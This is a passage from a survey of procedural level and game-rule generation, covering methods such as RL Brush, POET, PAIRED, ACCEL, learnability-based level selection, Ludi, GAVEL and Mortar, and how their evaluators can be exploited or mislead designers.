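The generated code has larger gaps. One published example counts the tiles of each kind and gives a bonus when the straight-line distances between the player, key and door are short, regardless of walls. Another bonus, for a "balanced distribution of monster types", goes to any level with at most three of each monster, including a level with none. The function doesn't check what the player meets on the way to the key. In a separate example, the language model's code was meant to reward good placement of keys and doors, but it called a function that did not exist, which a comment described as hypothetical.

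A language model could in principle write the check that the gate level needs, which a fixed list of five features can't express. A programmer reading the code could notice if the check was missing, but a designer who had supplied only the story would have to infer this from the levels.

### Suggestions that a person can refuse

*Mixed-Initiative Level Design with RL Brush* (Delarosa, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes an online level editor for Sokoban that leaves the decision on every edit to the user. As the user draws a level by hand, three trained PCGRL agents suggest edits, one agent for each of the narrow, turtle and wide representations. A fourth suggestion contains only the changes that at least two of the agents suggest. The user can apply a suggestion, alter the result by hand, or ignore it. Two settings control how many steps the agents look ahead and how much of the map around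 the user's last edit they can see.

With this arrangement, designers don't have to say in advance what they want. The designer of the gate level could refuse an edit that moved the key into the runner's path, even if they had never thought to forbid it.

Delarosa and colleagues put the editor online for about two weeks and recorded 75 sessions, 39 of them from start to finish. Users accepted at least one suggestion in 17 of those 39 sessions, and 9 of the 17 produced a playable level. Only 2 of the other 22 did. Sessions with more accepted suggestions tended to produce levels with longer solutions, but the correlation was weak (0.279). The suggestion based on agreement between agents was the most popular.

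These figures don't show that the suggestions caused the improvement. Users chose whether to accept suggestions, and those who did also interacted with the editor more. A person who spends longer on a level has more chances both to accept a suggestion and to make the level work. There was no tutorial, so some people may have left before they found the feature. Delarosa and colleagues say they cannot tell whether users preferred to work with the suggestions. A level's solvability and solution length are also weak evidence of whether users got the level they wanted.

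The user can catch a bad edit immediately if the fault is visible on the map, but many Sokoban faults appear only in play. Of the 17 sessions with accepted suggestions, 8 still ended without a playable level. Refusing a suggestion doesn't retrain the agents, so they can keep proposing the same kind of edit. Earle and colleagues, who developed their controllable generators the following year, thought the main limitation of RL Brush was that the designer could communicate with the agents only by changing the map.

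## Generators rewarded by how a player performs

The measurements, instructions and example levels discussed so far all describe the level itself. A simulation-based evaluator can instead reward the generator based on what happens when a trained agent plays the level. Designers then don't have to list what a good level contains, but they still have to decide which outcomes to reward.

### Why failure is a bad reward

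A designer who wants challenging levels might reward the generator whenever the player fails, but an impossible level then earns the maximum reward. In the platform game, a solid wall in front of the flag defeats every player on every attempt, so the generator can't earn more by placing pits carefully. The playing agent also learns nothing from the wall, because every action ends in the same failure.

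In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained a generator of this kind, called a minimax adversary, to place a player, a goal and obstacles on a grid. It built mazes with unreachable goals. In another experiment, the adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. The researchers limited its strength for the first 300 rounds of training. Once they removed the limit, the robot's reward fell to zero and stayed there.

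Rewarding the generator when the player succeeds has the opposite problem, since the safest level is an empty corridor. Placing obstacles at random avoids both extremes, but random blocks rarely form anything like a maze.

### Neither too hard nor too easy

The simplest remedy is to discard levels that are too easy or too hard. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) did this for a two-legged walker on a side-view course with gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. The walker earns points for moving forward and loses 100 for falling. A course counts as solved if the walker reaches the end with at least 230 points.

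POET begins with one walker on flat ground and builds a population of courses, each with its own walker. Once a walker scores 200 on its course, the program can copy the course with random changes, such as wider gaps. It keeps a new course only if the walker paired with it scores between 50 and 300 there. The program also regularly tries walkers on each other's courses and replaces a course's walker if another does better.

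Wang and colleagues took three difficult courses that POET had made and solved, and trained new walkers on them from scratch. The best scores from five attempts at each course were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. These walkers had learned to stop in front of an obstacle and stand still until time ran out, which avoided the penalty for falling. POET's walkers scored above 230 on the same courses after practising on other courses.

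The filter needs no theory of difficulty, but its limits of 50 and 300 suit only this walker and scoring system. A designer would have to find new limits for each game.

*Learning to Generate Levels From Nothing* (Bontrager and Togelius, 2020) uses a target that works for any game with a winner and a loser. In its system, Generative Playing Networks, the player receives 1 for winning and −1 for losing. If the player wins a fraction p of its attempts, its expected reward is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is zero when it wins half the time. The generator learns to make levels with an expected reward of zero. The player's neural network predicts the expected reward from a level's starting layout, and the generator uses these predictions to find changes to the layout that would bring the expected reward closer to zero.

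Bontrager and Togelius tested the method on a simple dungeon game with a key, a door and monsters. After 50 million frames of training, all the levels in a random sample were winnable, but they were mostly open rooms with few enemies, and the researchers judged them very simple for a person. They suspect that the player never learned a general way to play, so levels it had an even chance of winning were easy for anyone else. With training this long, the generator also tended to converge on a single design. Early in training, the player's network correctly predicted a loss on impossible levels, but it began to rate them more highly as they became rare, which could have become a serious problem in a longer run.

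### A generator and a solver that learn together

*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Procedural Content Generation* (Gisslén, Eakins and colleagues, 2021) describes two agents trained at the games company Electronic Arts: a generator that builds a track one piece at a time and a solver that tries to cross it. In their platform game, the generator chooses the distance, direction, height and size of the next block. It adds a block only when the solver has reached the latest one, so the solver has already crossed the track up to that point. In a second game, the generator uses the same method to build roads for a car.

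The generator also receives a control input, λ, between −1 and 1, which changes its reward:

r = Σ r_int λᵢαᵢ + r_ext Σ λᵢβᵢ

Here r_int is the reward for the generator's own actions, r_ext is the reward that depends on the solver's performance, and α and β are weights. The sums allow for several control inputs, but the platform game has only one. Because λ changes during training and the generator can observe it, a single generator learns to make both easy and hard tracks.

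In the platform game, λ determines the generator's reward when the solver fails. Gisslén and colleagues give this reward as λ × 10, but that would penalise the generator for the solver's failure at λ = −1, the setting that produced the hardest tracks. Their account of the results implies the opposite sign, so that the generator is rewarded for failure at λ = −1. The generator also receives a reward for the solver's progress at every setting, and a small penalty for each step when λ is negative.

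The researchers first trained the generator with a frozen solver, which had finished learning. At λ = −1, the generator converged on impossible jumps because the solver kept leaping into the gaps. When they then used a solver that kept learning, it stopped attempting jumps it could not make, and the generator converged on long jumps that were hard but passable.

Impossible gaps stopped being worthwhile because, when the solver won't jump, the generator gets no further reward for progress and loses reward for every step the solver waits. It gets more reward from a jump that the solver will attempt and sometimes miss. The frozen solver had a fixed weakness, which the generator exploited just as the folded corridor exploits an evaluator that counts steps.

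With the learning solver, the control input affected the tracks as follows:

| Control input | Solver's success rate | Average distance between blocks | Average block size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 6.73 m | 5.95 m |
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 6.98 m | 5.77 m |
| 0 | 0.88 | 7.15 m | 5.42 m |
| −0.5 | 0.74 | 7.11 m | 4.52 m |
| −1 | 0.69 | 7.46 m | 4.01 m |

The generator could make blocks between 4 and 6 metres wide, so it almost always used the smallest at −1 and the largest at 1. The distances between blocks changed much less, although the generator could have placed them up to 10 metres apart. Most of the extra difficulty therefore seems to come from having smaller blocks to land on. Gisslén and colleagues call this kind of difficulty "one-dimensional", since players differ in what they find hard.

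The solver also did better on unseen platform tracks, with a solve rate of 0.457, compared with 0.233 for a solver trained on tracks from hand-written random rules and 0.081 for one trained on a fixed track. It completed every test track at least once, while the fixed-track solver completed only a fifth of them and often ran off the edge, repeating moves it had memorised. A solver whose generator had always received λ = 1 reached 0.173, less than with the hand-written rules, so varying the difficulty mattered as well as adding the second agent.

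Solvers trained in other ways also did worse on the tracks that the generator made at low values of λ. The rule-trained solver, for example, fell from 0.776 at λ = 1 to 0.053 at λ = −1. The generator's jumps were therefore hard for more than just the solver it trained with, although all these solvers were programs with the same controls and observations.

### Rewarding the gap between two players

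A learning solver discourages impossible levels indirectly. Dennis and colleagues discouraged them directly by rewarding the generator for regret, the gap between the best score achievable on a level and the current agent's score. Regret is zero on an impossible level, because no agent can do better than fail, and on a level the current agent has mastered. They called the general problem of choosing training levels to suit an agent *unsupervised environment design*.

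The best achievable score is usually unknown, so their system, PAIRED, estimates it with a second player. The player they want to train is the protagonist, and the other is the antagonist. Both attempt each level several times, and the generator's reward is

estimated regret = antagonist's best return − protagonist's average return

If the generator builds an impassable wall, both players fail and the generator earns nothing. It earns a reward only for a level that the antagonist can complete and the protagonist either can't complete or completes less well.

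This reward also favours fairly easy levels when players earn more for finishing quickly. Suppose the antagonist gets 100 for reaching the flag, minus one per step, and the protagonist gets zero. A short level with one difficult jump might take 20 steps and give a regret of 80, while a long level with the same jump takes 70 steps and gives a regret of 30. The generator therefore starts with the simplest level the protagonist cannot finish, and has to find a harder one once the protagonist learns to finish it.

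Dennis and colleagues proved that the protagonist has the smallest possible worst-case regret if training reaches a particular kind of Nash equilibrium. In this equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only its own policy, and the generator and antagonist cannot do better by changing their policies together. If every success is worth much more than every failure, failing a solvable level causes more regret than succeeding inefficiently. So if a single policy can solve every solvable level, the protagonist will also solve them all. The theorem does not guarantee that training will reach this equilibrium.

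PAIRED produced more capable players than the alternatives. In a human-designed labyrinth that the agents had never seen, its protagonist succeeded in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for an agent trained by the minimax adversary. In a harder maze, the figures were 18% and 0%. Agents trained on random levels solved neither maze.

### Four levels and three scores

These rewards are easiest to compare on a few invented levels. In each, the runner gets 1 for touching the flag and 0 otherwise, and the engine has no glitch that lets anyone over the wall. The *solve rate* p is the fraction of the current agent's attempts that succeed. A third possible score, *learnability*, is p(1 − p).

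| Level | Solve rate p | Best possible score | Failure, 1 − p | Regret | Learnability, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat corridor (trivial) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Solid wall (impossible) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide pit (learnable) | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Gate and key (possible, never yet solved) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A generator rewarded when the agent fails gets no more reward for the gate level than for the wall. Regret ranks the gate level highest. Learnability ranks the pit highest and scores the gate level as if it were impossible, because the agent has never solved it.

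Learnability is easier to calculate than regret because a program can count successes, whereas regret depends on the best possible score. PAIRED's estimate of regret for the gate level would be zero if the antagonist had also failed to find the key. Maximising learnability is equivalent to the generator's goal in Generative Playing Networks, which is to minimise (2p − 1)². This equals 1 − 4p(1 − p), so even odds give both the smallest penalty and the highest learnability. However, Bontrager and Togelius used a network's prediction of p instead of counting successes.

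### Selecting and editing levels

A system can also use these scores without training a generator. *Prioritized Level Replay* (Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel, 2020) has the agent play random levels, scores each one, and replays high-scoring levels more often. The score is the average size of the agent's errors in predicting its own return. The agent's predictions are often wrong on levels at the edge of its ability, where it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, but its errors are small on levels far beyond its ability, because it expects to fail and does.

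A score describes the agent as it was when it last played the level, so it goes out of date. The probability of choosing a level for replay therefore combines two terms:

P = (1 − ρ) × P_score + ρ × P_staleness

The first term favours high scores, the second favours levels the agent has not played recently, and ρ sets their relative weight. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this rule.

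Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) showed in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that replay has a guarantee like PAIRED's if the scores measure regret and the agent learns only from replayed levels. New random levels then serve only as candidates for replay. In a car-racing game, this version trained on half as much data as ordinary replay and did better on copies of 20 Formula One tracks. It also beat PAIRED, which suggests that selecting from random levels can work better than training a generator, at least when useful levels are common enough to find by chance.

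High-regret levels become harder to find as levels grow. In *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022) therefore made small changes to levels that already had high estimated regret. In the maze experiments, their method, ACCEL, starts with empty rooms, adds or removes a few blocks, and keeps the result if its estimated regret is high enough. The method assumes that a small edit usually changes the regret only a little. ACCEL replaces POET's hand-chosen limits with estimated regret, which works across games, and trains one general player instead of many specialists.

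On random mazes of 51 by 51 tiles, much larger than any in training, ACCEL's agent succeeded 53% of the time and the replay agent 25%, while the other methods failed. In the walking game, ACCEL's agent scored almost three times as high as the replay agent.

### Estimates that measure something else

All these systems reward an estimate of regret, which a generator can raise without making a more useful level. In the car-racing game, PAIRED's generator did this by making simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist ended up driving badly even on simple tracks. Jiang and colleagues (2021) say that the generator "overexploits" the difference between the two players. The designing agent is exploiting its evaluator, which in this case is a pair of players that learn along with it.

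Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that PAIRED could perform about as well as the replay methods if all three agents explored more and the players sometimes copied each other. However, *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* reports that trained generators tend to perform worse than replay methods.

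A difficulty with replay is that its two usual estimates of regret both depend on the agent's predictions. Positive value loss averages how much better than predicted an attempt went, counting only the moments when it went better. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the agent's best return so far on the level and subtracts the return it now predicts.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked these estimates in a game in which a robot steers around obstacles. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly across solve rates from 0 to 1, and compared each level's scores with its solve rate. Maximum Monte Carlo did not correlate with learnability but correlated slightly with the solve rate, so it tended to favour levels that the agent could already solve. Positive value loss correlated weakly with learnability, but was so noisy that it also gave high scores to mastered levels. The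 researchers suspect that the agent predicts poorly because it sees only a small part of each level.

They proposed selecting levels directly by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's probability of solving the level. The first factor reflects how likely the agent is to have a success to learn from, and the second how much room it has to improve. By default, their method tries the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. To test the method, they sampled 10,000 solvable levels and compared agents trained with different methods on the levels where each agent did worst. Their method produced more robust agents than the replay methods and ACCEL did.

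The same paper also tested failure as a reward by selecting levels by 1 − p. The agent did about as well as with learnability when all unsolvable levels had been removed, but the score worked badly when they were left in, because it ranked them highest. Rewarding failure can therefore work if something else reliably removes the impossible levels, though for many games that is the main difficulty.

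Learnability can also be misleading. If a gate opens at random on half of all attempts, p stays at 0.5 however long the agent practises, so the level keeps the highest possible learnability. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to games that have no such randomness and end only in success or failure. Counting successes also takes extra play, which is quick in their simulator but might be slow in a commercial game.

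Even measuring regret exactly would not solve every problem. Suppose two doors look identical but one hides a pit, and the safe door changes from level to level. The best policy for each separate level picks the right door, but an agent that cannot tell the levels apart has to guess, so it can never eliminate all of its regret. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a generator seeking the highest regret can keep choosing levels like this even when the agent could still improve on others. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, continued to learn in cases where ordinary regret training stalled.

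### Replies from 2026

*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* argues that the usual regret estimates miss the hardest levels. In its example, which closely resembles the gate level, the player can ignore the key in most random mazes, but in a few a locked door blocks the only route. Attempts at these few mazes tend to go worse than predicted, so positive value loss is low. Maximum Monte Carlo is also low until at least one attempt goes well.

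The paper's new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, uses the most promising moment of an attempt. Suppose the agent predicts a return of 5 at the start of the gate level. It reaches the key by chance, and its prediction rises to 60 because keys have been useful elsewhere, but then it falls on the spikes. If that prediction was right, a perfect player could have got at least 60, ignoring the cost of steps, so the agent's regret is at least 55. The full method averages such comparisons over the whole attempt. It identified challenging levels better than the older estimates did, and it improved the results of every environment design method in the paper's tests.

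However, an agent can also make an optimistic prediction on an impossible level, so the method gives a score of zero to any level the agent has never solved. The gate level therefore scores zero until the first lucky success, just as it does with learnability. After that, at a solve rate of 0.02, its learnability is only about 0.02, but the new estimate can still be high.

The same researchers had their generator build each part of a level only when the player was about to see it, so that it received a reward for each part instead of one for the whole level. With the new estimate, this generator matched or beat replay in small environments and substantially outperformed it in larger ones. Generators may therefore be worth the difficulty of training them when useful levels are too rare to find at random.

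*Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues, 2026) studied the player instead of the score, using agents trained on physics puzzles of three sizes. On the largest puzzles, replay kept prioritizing levels with low solve rates and low learnability. Meanwhile, the agent's network deteriorated. Its weights grew, and its predictions became worse at ranking good outcomes above bad ones.

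They then kept the selection rule but changed how the network learned, mainly by limiting the size of its weights. Agents solved more levels, and the change also helped with ACCEL and with selection by learnability. These experiments show that a level's score depends on the condition of the player as well as on the level, so a designer can't tell from a low solve rate alone whether the level is too hard or the agent has become worse at learning. They don't show that growing weights caused the original decline.

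### Good practice and good play

Unsupervised environment design generates levels to train the agent that plays them. Researchers judged PAIRED, replay and ACCEL mainly by how well the trained agent handled new levels, so the results are weak evidence that people would enjoy the training levels. Dennis and colleagues suggest that the approach may be unnecessary for games whose designers can easily list the important cases.

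The two purposes overlap somewhat, because an agent in training and a human player both need levels they can finish, and both get little from a level that is just a corridor. The racing tracks with the highest estimated regret also looked more like real circuits than random tracks did. When Gisslén and colleagues played tracks made at different control settings, they noticed clear differences and found those made at −1 harder, but they did not report a study with other players.

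What is hard for an agent may be easy for a person, and vice versa. An agent that acts on every frame can make a jump that needs exact timing, while a person using a controller may find it frustrating. But an agent may need millions of attempts to discover that a key opens a gate. ACCEL's agents learned to solve large mazes by roughly following the left-hand wall. Mazes that teach this habit are useful for training, but a person who already knows the trick might find them tedious.

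A solve rate also does not show how the player succeeded. The gate level and a version with the key directly in the runner's path could both have p = 0.5. Failure, regret and learnability can then give both levels the same score, although the designer wanted only the gate level.

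## Inventing rules and judging them by automated play

The generators described so far mostly made levels for games that already had rules. A solver reaching the flag was a meaningful result because that was the known goal of the game. A program that invents rules has no established goal to test against. Nobody has played the new game, so there are no experts to imitate and no records of good play.

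Nielsen, Barros and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Generating Arcade Game Rules with VGDL*, compare automated game design with other kinds of automated design. Engineers can test an aircraft wing in a wind tunnel, and a trained reader can check a proof step by step, but a game has to be played to judge its quality. A program that designs games therefore needs a way to play them, and someone has to decide which features of that play indicate a good game.

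### Learnability as a stand-in for fun

*Automatic Game Design* (Togelius, 2008) describes an experiment by Togelius and Jürgen Schmidhuber in which an evolutionary algorithm wrote the rules of small arcade games. Every game used the same simple maze, where the player moved one cell at a time among red, green and blue "things". The rules set the target score, the time limit, how many things of each colour there were, how they moved, and what happened when they touched each other or the player. A rough version of *Pac-Man*, for example, has red things that add to the score and disappear, and green things that wander and kill the player.

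No existing program could play every game in this space, so the evaluator had to learn each game before scoring it. It worked in two stages:

1. A player that chose its moves at random tried the game. If it could win, the game got a negative score.
2. Otherwise, a second evolutionary algorithm trained neural networks to play the game for a set number of generations. The best result that any network achieved became the game's score.

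The idea behind this came partly from the game designer Raph Koster, who had argued in a book that games are fun because players learn from them, and partly from Schmidhuber's work on curiosity. Togelius describes a good game as one that a novice cannot win but can gradually learn to win. To get from there to a score, the argument needs four premises, and there are counterexamples to all of them:

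- *Fun in games comes from learning.* People also enjoy bingo, which has almost nothing to learn, for the suspense and the company.
- *If players can keep learning a game, it is fun.* Suppose a game shows the same 200 arrows in the same order every time, and the player has to press the matching keys from memory. Players would improve for weeks and be bored throughout.
- *If a neural network can learn a game, people can too.* A network might adapt, over thousands of attempts, to a pattern of movement too fast for anyone to follow.
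- *The best score after training shows how much there was to learn.* If heading for the nearest red thing always wins, a network may find this habit almost at once. The game still gets full marks, provided that random moves don't win it.

The last problem showed up in the results. Koster, in *Researchers work on procedural fun*, noted that the games with the highest scores were the easiest to win, while the fun ones would lie somewhere between easy and impossible. The theory is about improvement, but the evaluator recorded only where the improvement ended. (A recent system, described by Cheng (2026), in *PlayCraft*, measures how much an agent improves between attempts.)

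The experiment produced a couple of games, "none of them very interesting in itself" according to Togelius, though he said they proved that the method ran. A commenter objected that nobody had compared the scores with ratings from human players, and Togelius agreed.

### Board games scored by self-play

*Evolutionary Game Design* (Browne and Maire, 2010) describes Ludi, a system that invented board games and scored them through self-play, in which computer players compete against each other. Ludi stored the rules of each game as a tree and bred new games by swapping and altering branches. It discarded games with serious flaws and scored the rest on a set of criteria. Some criteria were fairly objective, such as whether both sides had an equal chance of winning. Others were meant to measure excitement or unpredictability from how the lead changed during play.

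Ludi had a major advantage over the 2008 experiment because its criteria had some connection to human taste before the search began. According to Browne's 2012 prize entry, also titled *Evolutionary Game Design*, the criteria had already been correlated with scores that human players gave to games.

According to Browne's slides for the entry, Ludi bred 1,389 valid new games from 79 existing ones, and 19 of the new games were playable. Among these 19, human testers and Ludi both ranked Ndengrod first. The testers ranked Yavalath second, and Ludi ranked it fourth.

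In Yavalath, players take turns placing pieces on a hexagonal board. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. Suppose White has pieces on the first, second and fourth cells of a line. White threatens to fill the third cell and win, so Black has to play there. If that move also gives Black three in a row in another direction, Black loses. White can therefore win by forcing a sequence of replies, which isn't obvious from the two rules.

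A Spanish publisher released both games in 2009. By 2012, Yavalath ranked 99th among more than 4,300 abstract games on BoardGameGeek, a large website for board game enthusiasts. Browne was writing to win a prize, and enthusiasts' votes are a rough measure. But the voters had no connection to the criteria Ludi was optimising, so the evidence for Yavalath's quality is unusually good for an automatically designed game. It supports Ludi's shortlist more than its exact scores, because Ludi ranked three other games higher.

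Self-play scores can also be much narrower than Ludi's. *RuleSmith* (2026) adjusts the numerical rules of a small strategy game in which an Empire fights Nomads. Two language models read the rulebook and play each other, so the system doesn't have to train new players whenever the rules change. It then tries to minimise

imbalance = |w_E − 0.5| + |w_N − 0.5| + 0.5w_D

where w_E and w_N are the shares of games won by each side and w_D is the share of draws. If the Empire wins 60%, the Nomads win 20% and the rest are draws, the imbalance is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. A coin toss would score a perfect zero. The formula is useful for tuning a game that someone already likes, but it can't tell whether a game is worth playing.

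### A learning agent as the judge

Most systems that tested rules by automated play used players that did not learn, such as search programs. Jara Gonzalez, Cooper and Guzdial (2023) argued in *Mechanic Maker 2.0* that these are poor substitutes for people, who learn new rules by trial and error and can't time their moves to a single frame. Their system used a search program to write the rules and a reinforcement learning agent to judge them.

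They rebuilt the test level of an earlier system, Mechanic Miner. The player starts on the left, a trophy stands on the right, and between them is a T-shaped obstacle too high to jump. The program has to invent an ability that gets the player past it. Each ability has a condition and an effect, such as "if the player's height is below 8, add 9 to it", and the player decides when to use it. The effect can change the player's jump force, speed, or horizontal or vertical position.

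The search starts with four random rules and keeps the best one that lets the agent reach the trophy. It then tries four slight variations at a time until three rounds in a row bring no improvement. For each rule, five copies of the agent learn to play from scratch with PPO, the algorithm used in PCGRL, for 2,000 episodes each. Training takes 5 to 15 minutes per rule. For comparison, Jara Gonzalez and colleagues ran the same search with A*, a standard algorithm that finds the shortest route and doesn't learn.

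The two judges favoured different rules:

| | Learning agent | A* |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct rules found | 20 | 12 |
| Rules that change jump force | 15% | 26% |
| Rules that change speed | 45% | none |
| Rules that change horizontal position | 5% | none |
| Rules that change vertical position | 35% | 74% |
| Similarity among 12 of the rules (396 = identical) | 206 | 261 |

A* favoured abilities that lifted the player over the obstacle by the shortest route. The learning agent also used speed, including a boost that carried the player straight through the wall. It had more trouble with jump force, probably because a stronger jump helps only in the right place, which an agent acting partly at random often misses. Each judge therefore favoured rules that suited how it played. Jara Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that people may find the learning agent's rules more usable, but they didn't test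 the rules with human players.

The score was meant to favour abilities that players would combine with the ordinary moves, and to exclude any that carried the player to the trophy on their own. It compared how often the agent used the new ability with how often it used the ordinary moves. But the agent sometimes moved away from the trophy first and then used a powerful ability to reach it. The detour added ordinary moves to the count, which made the ability look well integrated.

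Jara Gonzalez and colleagues describe this as the agent exploiting the score. However, the agent's reward didn't include the balance between old and new moves. It did include a bonus for every movement, which may be enough to explain the detours. If so, the agent was just following its reward, and the search selected rules that happened to score well because of how the agent moved. Either way, a bad rule gets a good score, but changing the agent's reward might fix this as well as changing the evaluator would.

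The published formula for the score has a problem of its own:

score = T + (1 − |M − N| / max(M, N)) × S − O

T is the number of steps to the trophy, M and N count the uses of the old moves and the new rule, S is a weight, and O counts how often the agent left the level. The search selects rules with low scores. The middle term equals S if the agent uses the old moves and the new rule 100 times each, and zero if it never uses the new rule. When S is positive, the formula therefore favours a rule that the agent ignores. It also favours rules that send the agent out of the level more often. As printed, the formula works against the stated aim, though the program may have used different signs.

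A new ability also needs situations where players can use it. *Embedded Mechanics Generation* (Jara Gonzalez, 2025) extends the work by generating levels and enemies to go with each ability, including enemies that players can defeat only by using it. It generates the levels through inpainting, which blanks out part of an existing level and has a model fill the gap. *Reconstructing Existing Levels through Level Inpainting* (2023) had proposed using inpainting to add abilities, items and enemies to finished games.

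Jara Gonzalez reports that learning agents lead to more diverse and "human-like" discoveries, while A* is more stable and less creative. The 2023 results support the claim about diversity but not "human-like", because there were no human players to compare against. Jara Gonzalez also proposes a measure called Design Impact Accuracy, which would assess how well the generated levels and enemies support a new ability. This could expose an ability that has no use in the game. It would be less useful for identifying a tedious ability, since a generator can always make one necessary by adding an enemy that nothing else can defeat.

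### Do better players win?

Another approach is to have several players of known strength play the same game. If the game rewards skill, the stronger players should reliably do better. *Evolving Game Skill-Depth using General Video Game AI Agents* (2017) calls this property skill depth and traces the idea of measuring it this way to work by Nielsen and colleagues. Unlike the 2008 measure, this approach doesn't require a player to learn each new game from scratch, because general search programs can play any game they can simulate.

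The simplest way to judge rules by automated play is to compare how well a capable player does with how well a random one does. *General Video Game AI* (2018), a survey, reports that Nielsen and colleagues used the gap between the two to generate arcade games. Most were interesting to play, but a few had lost the original game's core challenge. A large gap may only mean that the random player does very badly.

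*The N-Tuple Bandit Evolutionary Algorithm for Automatic Game Improvement* (2017) used three players and scored each game by the smaller of two gaps:

score = min(strong − middling, middling − weak)

If the players' results are 90, 85 and 10, the score is only 5, because the strong player barely beats the middling one. Results of 90, 50 and 10 score 40. But each player tried each game only once, so a lucky result could change the score.

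### GAVEL

In *GAVEL*, Todd, Piette and colleagues (2024) applied the comparison with a random player to board games. They trained a language model to fill in one hidden part of a game's rules at a time, using 574 games written in Ludii, the successor to Ludi's rule language. The model then rewrote parts of 14 games it had not trained on. To keep the results varied, the system sorted games by their features into 1,600 cells and kept only the best game in each.

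The system starts with tests that need little computation. It rejects games that don't compile or have no legal moves, then uses 100 rounds of random play to remove games that are very one-sided or seldom offer a choice. A tree-search player, which looks ahead by simulating possible continuations, then plays ten games against a copy of itself and ten against a random player. Its share of wins against the random player is the game's "strategic depth". The other measures are balance, how often games end without a draw, how often they finish, how often players have a choice, and how much of the board they use.

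The final score is the harmonic mean of the six measures, so one low measure reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary average. A game that scores 1 on five measures and 0.1 on depth has an ordinary average of 0.85 but a harmonic mean of 6 / (5 + 10) = 0.4.

Over three runs, GAVEL filled an average of 118 cells with games that passed the basic tests. The same language model without the evolutionary search filled 89, and GPT-4o filled 85. About 27 of GAVEL's games were in cells that no existing Ludii game occupied, though its lead on this measure was not statistically significant.

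People familiar with the Ludii collection then tried promising games and picked out a few they found particularly interesting. One was YavaGo, a descendant of Yavalath. In YavaGo, five in a row wins, four in a row loses, and players can capture pieces by surrounding them, as in Go. But other games contained rules that never came into play, such as dice that nobody rolled. Ludii had no way to report which rules a game had used, so the score couldn't penalise unused ones. Todd and colleagues say that a good score is "far from sufficient" evidence that a game is interesting. The depth measure is easy to satisfy, since a player that looks ahead should beat a random one in almost any game where choices matter.

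### Mortar

Nasir, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mortar*, used a stricter version with five players. Three are tree-search players that run 100,000, 10,000 and 1,000 simulations, one moves at random, and one does nothing. The system ranks them by how often they win and compares this ranking with the expected one, using a statistic called Kendall's tau:

τ = (C − D) / 10

Five players form ten pairs. C is the number of pairs in the expected order and D is the number in reverse order, so τ is 1 for a perfect match and −1 for a complete reversal.

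A language model, GPT-4o-mini, writes each game mechanic as code. Mortar then builds complete games around the mechanic by adding others one at a time, and calculates τ for each game. One of these games, *AllyCraft*, in which players summon allies and fight enemies, scored 0.8 because the do-nothing player beat the random player, whose actions lost it points. In *TreasureHunt*, which scored 0.4, only the strongest player finished in its expected place. Nasir and colleagues point out that *TreasureHunt* offers little once a player has found the best route.

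Mortar keeps mechanics rather than games, so it has to divide the credit for a good game among its mechanics. It uses a version of the Shapley value, a game-theory method that averages how much each part adds to the possible combinations of the others. Mortar counts any combination it hasn't built as zero, which can distort the result. Suppose a summoning mechanic scores 0.4 alone and 0.8 when combined with trading. Every game Mortar builds to test summoning includes it, so trading alone is never built and counts as zero. Summoning is then credited with 0.6 and trading with 0.2. If trading alone would also have scored 0.8, the correct shares would be 0.2 for summoning and 0.6 for trading.

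Only about 17% of the games that Mortar generated worked. The mechanics it kept scored 31.2 in total, compared with 25.4 when the system always added the highest-rated mechanics and 9.9 when it added mechanics at random.

Ten people also compared six of the games in pairs. Nasir and colleagues added up the votes for interesting, novel, fun and easy to understand, and subtracted the votes for frustrating:

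| Pair | τ | Players' total |
|---|---|---|
| *HuntBreakout* / *TreasureHunt* | 0.5 / 0.4 | 22 / 3 |
| *AllyCraft* / *CrystalCavernsCommander* | 0.8 / 0.3 | 17 / 6 |
| *MagneticProwess* / *HeroHunt* | 0.6 / 0.3 | 10 / 16 |

Players' preferences matched the ranking by τ for two pairs and contradicted it for the third. Random guessing would do at least as well half the time, so the study can't be used to tell whether τ predicts what people like. The size of the difference in τ was also a poor guide to the size of the difference in players' preferences, which was largest for the pair with the closest τ values.

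### A bad game with a perfect score

Suppose a runner passes eight pairs of identical doors, choosing left or right each time. Only one of the 256 possible routes leads to the treasure. The correct route never changes, and the runner learns only at the end whether every choice was right.

Five players try it. Three of them can test random routes in a copy of the game before they set off. These three take the winning route if they find it and fail otherwise.

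| Player | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Tests 1,000 routes | 98% |
| Tests 100 routes | 32% |
| Tests 10 routes | 4% |
| Chooses doors at random | 0.4% |
| Stands still | 0% |

Over enough attempts, the players finish in the expected order, so τ is 1. A person would have to guess and start again, perhaps a hundred times or more, and would have nothing left to do after finding the treasure. The stronger players win only because they can try more routes in advance, which the game doesn't let a person practise.

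Good games can fail the same test. If none of the five players ever finds the key in the gate level, they all lose every time, so the test cannot rank them.

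## When a design system builds on a flaw in the engine

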